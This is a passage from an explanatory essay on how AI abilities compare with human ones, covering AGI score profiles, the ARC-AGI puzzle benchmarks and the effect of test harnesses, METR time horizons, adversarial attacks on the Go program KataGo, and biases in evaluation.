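| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost many points on tasks most adults find easy. The storage tasks include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. In retrieval, GPT-5 produced ideas quickly but scored zero for avoiding invented facts. A grader might test this by asking how Napoleon won his South African campaign, when he never fought there. GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning, such as identifying which flat shape folds into a cube.

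The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only these two models in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also relies on the 2025 scores. Later progress in knowledge, mathematics and reasoning could have raised the total only slightly, because full marks in all three would have taken GPT-5 from 57 to 61. The other 39 missing points are in memory, the senses and speed.

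A total score can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores because strengths can offset weaknesses. One alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 would score 0% on this measure because its score for long-term storage is zero. A single point for storage would raise the result to about 49%, so the geometric mean exaggerates small changes near zero.

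### What a human template leaves out

The ten abilities don't cover everything people can do. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left six physical or sensory abilities out of the list of human abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. They did this to measure cognition rather than sensory or physical ability.

The template also leaves out abilities that people lack, such as telling apart two yellow lights that look identical to the human eye or guessing from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. It caps each score at the level of a highly proficient adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proves new theorems would get the same 10 points. The template can therefore show gaps below the human level closing, but not whether the profile above that level is becoming more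 even.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that fixing the list of tasks in advance stops a system from passing by excelling on a favourable selection, because nobody can drop the unfavourable tasks after seeing its results. It also notes that the definition doesn't require a system to carry its skills over to new conditions, and doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough.

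### The strongest systems in late 2026

No single system leads on everything. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, with a score of 65. At the end of that month, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) ranked the same model eighth on Arena, where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, 25 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which means users would prefer Gemini's answer about 54% of the time. Arena's rankings reflect users' taste as well as the models' ability. Fable 5.2 came first on Arena's separate list for web development.

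The strongest systems match or exceed most educated adults in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise finds that some systems have matched or passed human baselines on particular kinds of task. Most of the leading models on Arena's list accept a million tokens at once. That helps less than one might expect with scores for working memory, where GPT-5 already had full marks for text and lost its points on pictures, sounds and combinations of the two.

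In early 2026, *Do we already have AGI?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, listed tasks at which AI was still worse than almost everyone. They included managing a project for more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. Models also often failed at simple web navigation and were poor at judging their own confidence. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, with software that let it act as an agent, would score higher than GPT-5 on the ten abilities, especially memory, but still below 100%.

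Lists like this go out of date quickly. Todd also wrote that the best models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten one. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its September model is the best in the world at using a computer, but the best AI system at a task may still be worse than a person.

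### A puzzle gap that closed in fourteen months

The largest measured change has been in reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can solve these puzzles without special training. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to above 90% in July 2026.

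That same July, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) published a chart of tasks on which, according to its title, people have durable advantages over AI. The chart included ARC-AGI-2, with a best AI score of 4.9%, but people had already lost their advantage on that benchmark.

ARC Prize released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, people solved all 135 games, while the best AI score at launch was 0.37%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

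These scores are so low partly because of how ARC Prize calculates them. It divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the system needs, then squares the result. A system that finishes a level in 100 actions when a person needs 10 therefore scores 1%. A system gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than a person. If every level counts equally, a system scores about 63% whether it finishes all of them with 26% more actions than people or matches people on 63% of them and fails the rest.

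### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the September model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes a model its observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

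The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. Among runs that succeeded in both harnesses, those in the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW corrects this comparison, because the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

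OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when it tripled Sol's score by letting the model keep its reasoning and condense its history. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same help, so its score is fairer for comparing models with one another. There is a good case for using the Provider Adapter score to compare a model with people, because people don't lose their train of thought after every move. A person who had to play from notes alone would probably do worse too. Both scores measure the model and the harness together. Some of the apparent weakness in reasoning was a weakness in memory, and software outside the network removed much of it.

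Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. A person might do something similar with a pencil, but many would presumably learn the game by feel.

### Half the time and four times in five

A system can reach the human level on a task and still be too unreliable to do it alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, and the much shorter length that it completes 80% of the time.

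METR first estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take humans 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% reliability, and tasks that take 25 minutes with 80% reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months later, the first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% estimate had more than doubled, while the 80% estimate had barely changed. METR has since revised its tasks and raised its 50% estimates for both models, and the margins of error are wide.

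A simple model shows how large a gap to expect. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

and it reaches 80% at about 0.32 × h. That would be 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured figures are much lower, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. Some short tasks must have been unusually hard for these models, which is the jagged profile again in another form.

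If the 50% and 80% horizons keep doubling at the same rate, the 80% horizon will trail the 50% horizon by a fixed time. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have to double between three and four times to match its 50% horizon. The lag is longer for higher success rates. On the simple model, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours reaches 99% only on tasks shorter than about 14 minutes. By May 2026, METR considered its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks, so it can't easily tell whether the gap is narrowing among the newest models. METR also takes its task lengths from people who finished the tasks, so the horizons don't show how often people fail.

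### Physical work and learning on the job

Robots' physical skills are improving in controlled settings. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. If its errors are independent, it has an even chance of sorting 17 parts in a row without a mistake. A kitchen changes every day, unlike a factory, which can have the same parts arrive in the same place every time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* still lists household tasks among the things people do better than robots.

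The inability to learn on the job may be the AI weakness that matters most at work. New employees make fewer mistakes over time, but a language model's weights normally stay the same as it works. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate by giving a model a long context in place of lasting memory and a search engine in place of reliable recall. They argue that these workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", mask weaknesses. Even a long context, they say, fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

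The criticism that the workaround masks a weakness is only partly fair, since people also write things down. The more important question is whether the workaround still works when the task gets longer or changes. The Provider Adapter works very well for a game, but Astra's result doesn't show that a model that has played a hundred games learns the next one faster.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to odd moves

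Unevenness can also occur within a single skill. The Go program KataGo is stronger than any human player. In 2022, researchers trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won nearly every game, although ordinary amateurs could beat it.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's own groups, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo reacts too late to save the ring and loses a large part of the board. A competent human player would see the danger many moves earlier. One hypothesis is that the network evaluates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone, and that this method fails when the stones form a loop. A strong amateur who had studied the trick used it to beat the program without computer help during the game.

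Researchers later tried several defences. They trained KataGo on positions of this kind, put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a Go program with a different network design. Some of these defences worked well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended version, mostly with new variations on the ring.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the attacker played a huge number of games against an opponent that never learned from losing. Nobody can stop a human champion from learning and search for weaknesses in the same way, though such a search might find some. But a person who lost a few games to the ring would learn to watch for it. The case also shows that a weakness can persist after developers have specifically tried to fix it, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

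### When a comparison misleads

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies to machines an old distinction between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does in a particular test). A toddler who understands a sentence may fail to point at the right picture because she is tired. Firestone recommends putting people and machines under similar constraints before drawing conclusions about competence. The experiment in which people guessed a computer's labels for strange pictures did this by giving them the computer's list of labels.

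Good performance can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions during training. Kearns cites studies in which scores changed sharply when researchers only reworded questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to check for this by rephrasing the tasks.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two human-centred biases in tests of language models. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when it failed for an incidental reason, such as unclear instructions or too little room to write out the steps. The other is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Conditions were unequal in tests of sentences nested inside one another, where people received instructions and practice but language models received neither. When the DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen gave large models a few examples,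 they did better than the people had.

Avoiding these two biases does not mean excusing every failure or treating all methods as equally good. A program that stores the answers to a thousand sums is flawed because it fails on any sum it has not stored, not because its method is unlike a person's. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers should find out how widely a method works before they reject it.

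Test designers also choose tasks because machines fail at them. The University of Sydney (2026) describes how the designers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of graduate-level questions, tried each question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model got right. When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. These low scores show that the filter worked, not how AI compares with people, most of whom would also do very badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a similar habit over a longer period, in which people considered chess a high point of human intellect until machines mastered it.

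Some comparisons between AI and humans use a human score that nobody has measured. For household and office tasks, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets the human score at 100% because people routinely do such tasks. But people sometimes make mistakes, such as burning dinner or losing an invoice, so their true score is lower.

### Scales that measure demands

One remedy is to describe what each question demands, so that a score no longer depends on which questions a designer chose. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Two of the scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, which can make it harder without requiring more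 of any one ability. For example, ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but they need no more mathematical skill.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

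Profiles like this can show why a model fails as well as how often. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. Across 15 language models, larger size mainly raised abilities in knowledge. Training models to reason at length improved their abilities in logic and mathematics, as one would expect, and also in understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

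The scales also showed that some tests don't measure what their names suggest. A civil service exam meant to test logic also depends heavily on several other abilities, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor logic.

The ratings can also predict success on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to make these predictions and measured how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question an AI model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%, while the program scored 84% on questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new tests. These averages give more weight to stronger models. A language model trained on the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

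Zhou and colleagues tested only language models, all now old, and only on text. To compare machines with people, researchers would have to give people the same questions. The *ADELE technical blog* says that the underlying abilities may be found in humans, animals and machines. But people wrote the scales, and the amount of work in a question is measured by how long a competent person would need. The choice of abilities is also open to dispute. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI systems, while *A Definition of AGI* gives them 20 of its 100 points, 13 of which GPT-5 lost.

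### Closing gaps or moving ones

On one reading of this evidence, gaps close once developers aim at them. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to above 90% in fourteen months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six, even in the Standard harness. On the other reading, new gaps open as tasks change. ARC Prize needed a new test because models had caught up on the old ones, and at first they scored almost nothing on the new one.

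The history of such tests doesn't show which reading is right, because designers look for tasks that AI fails. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task, and AI is worse than people at 400 of them one year and at 50 a few years later. If a designer builds a test from 40 failures each time, the first scores will be close to zero both times, even though seven-eighths of the gaps have closed. How fast scores then rise is better evidence, and so far it supports the first reading for tasks with quick, clear scoring. It provides little evidence about tasks with slow feedback, such as running a project for a month. The defences of KataGo support the second reading, since each repair left room for a new attack.

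Better data would start with a large sample of tasks that nobody chose for being hard or easy for machines, such as a random selection from what people do at work and at home. Researchers would test ordinary people, experts and each new generation of AI on these tasks, keeping the tasks secret and the rules about harnesses the same. Every year they would draw a fresh sample by the same method. If gaps are closing, the share of tasks on which AI does worse than people should fall as fast in the fresh samples as in the original one, and it should also fall on tasks that developers never targeted. If gaps are only moving, AI should improve more on the original sample than on the fresh ones. Researchers should also record success at 80% and 99% reliability and let attackers search for weaknesses with a fixed budget, because a system could match people on every average and still lose to an attack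 like the ring in Go.
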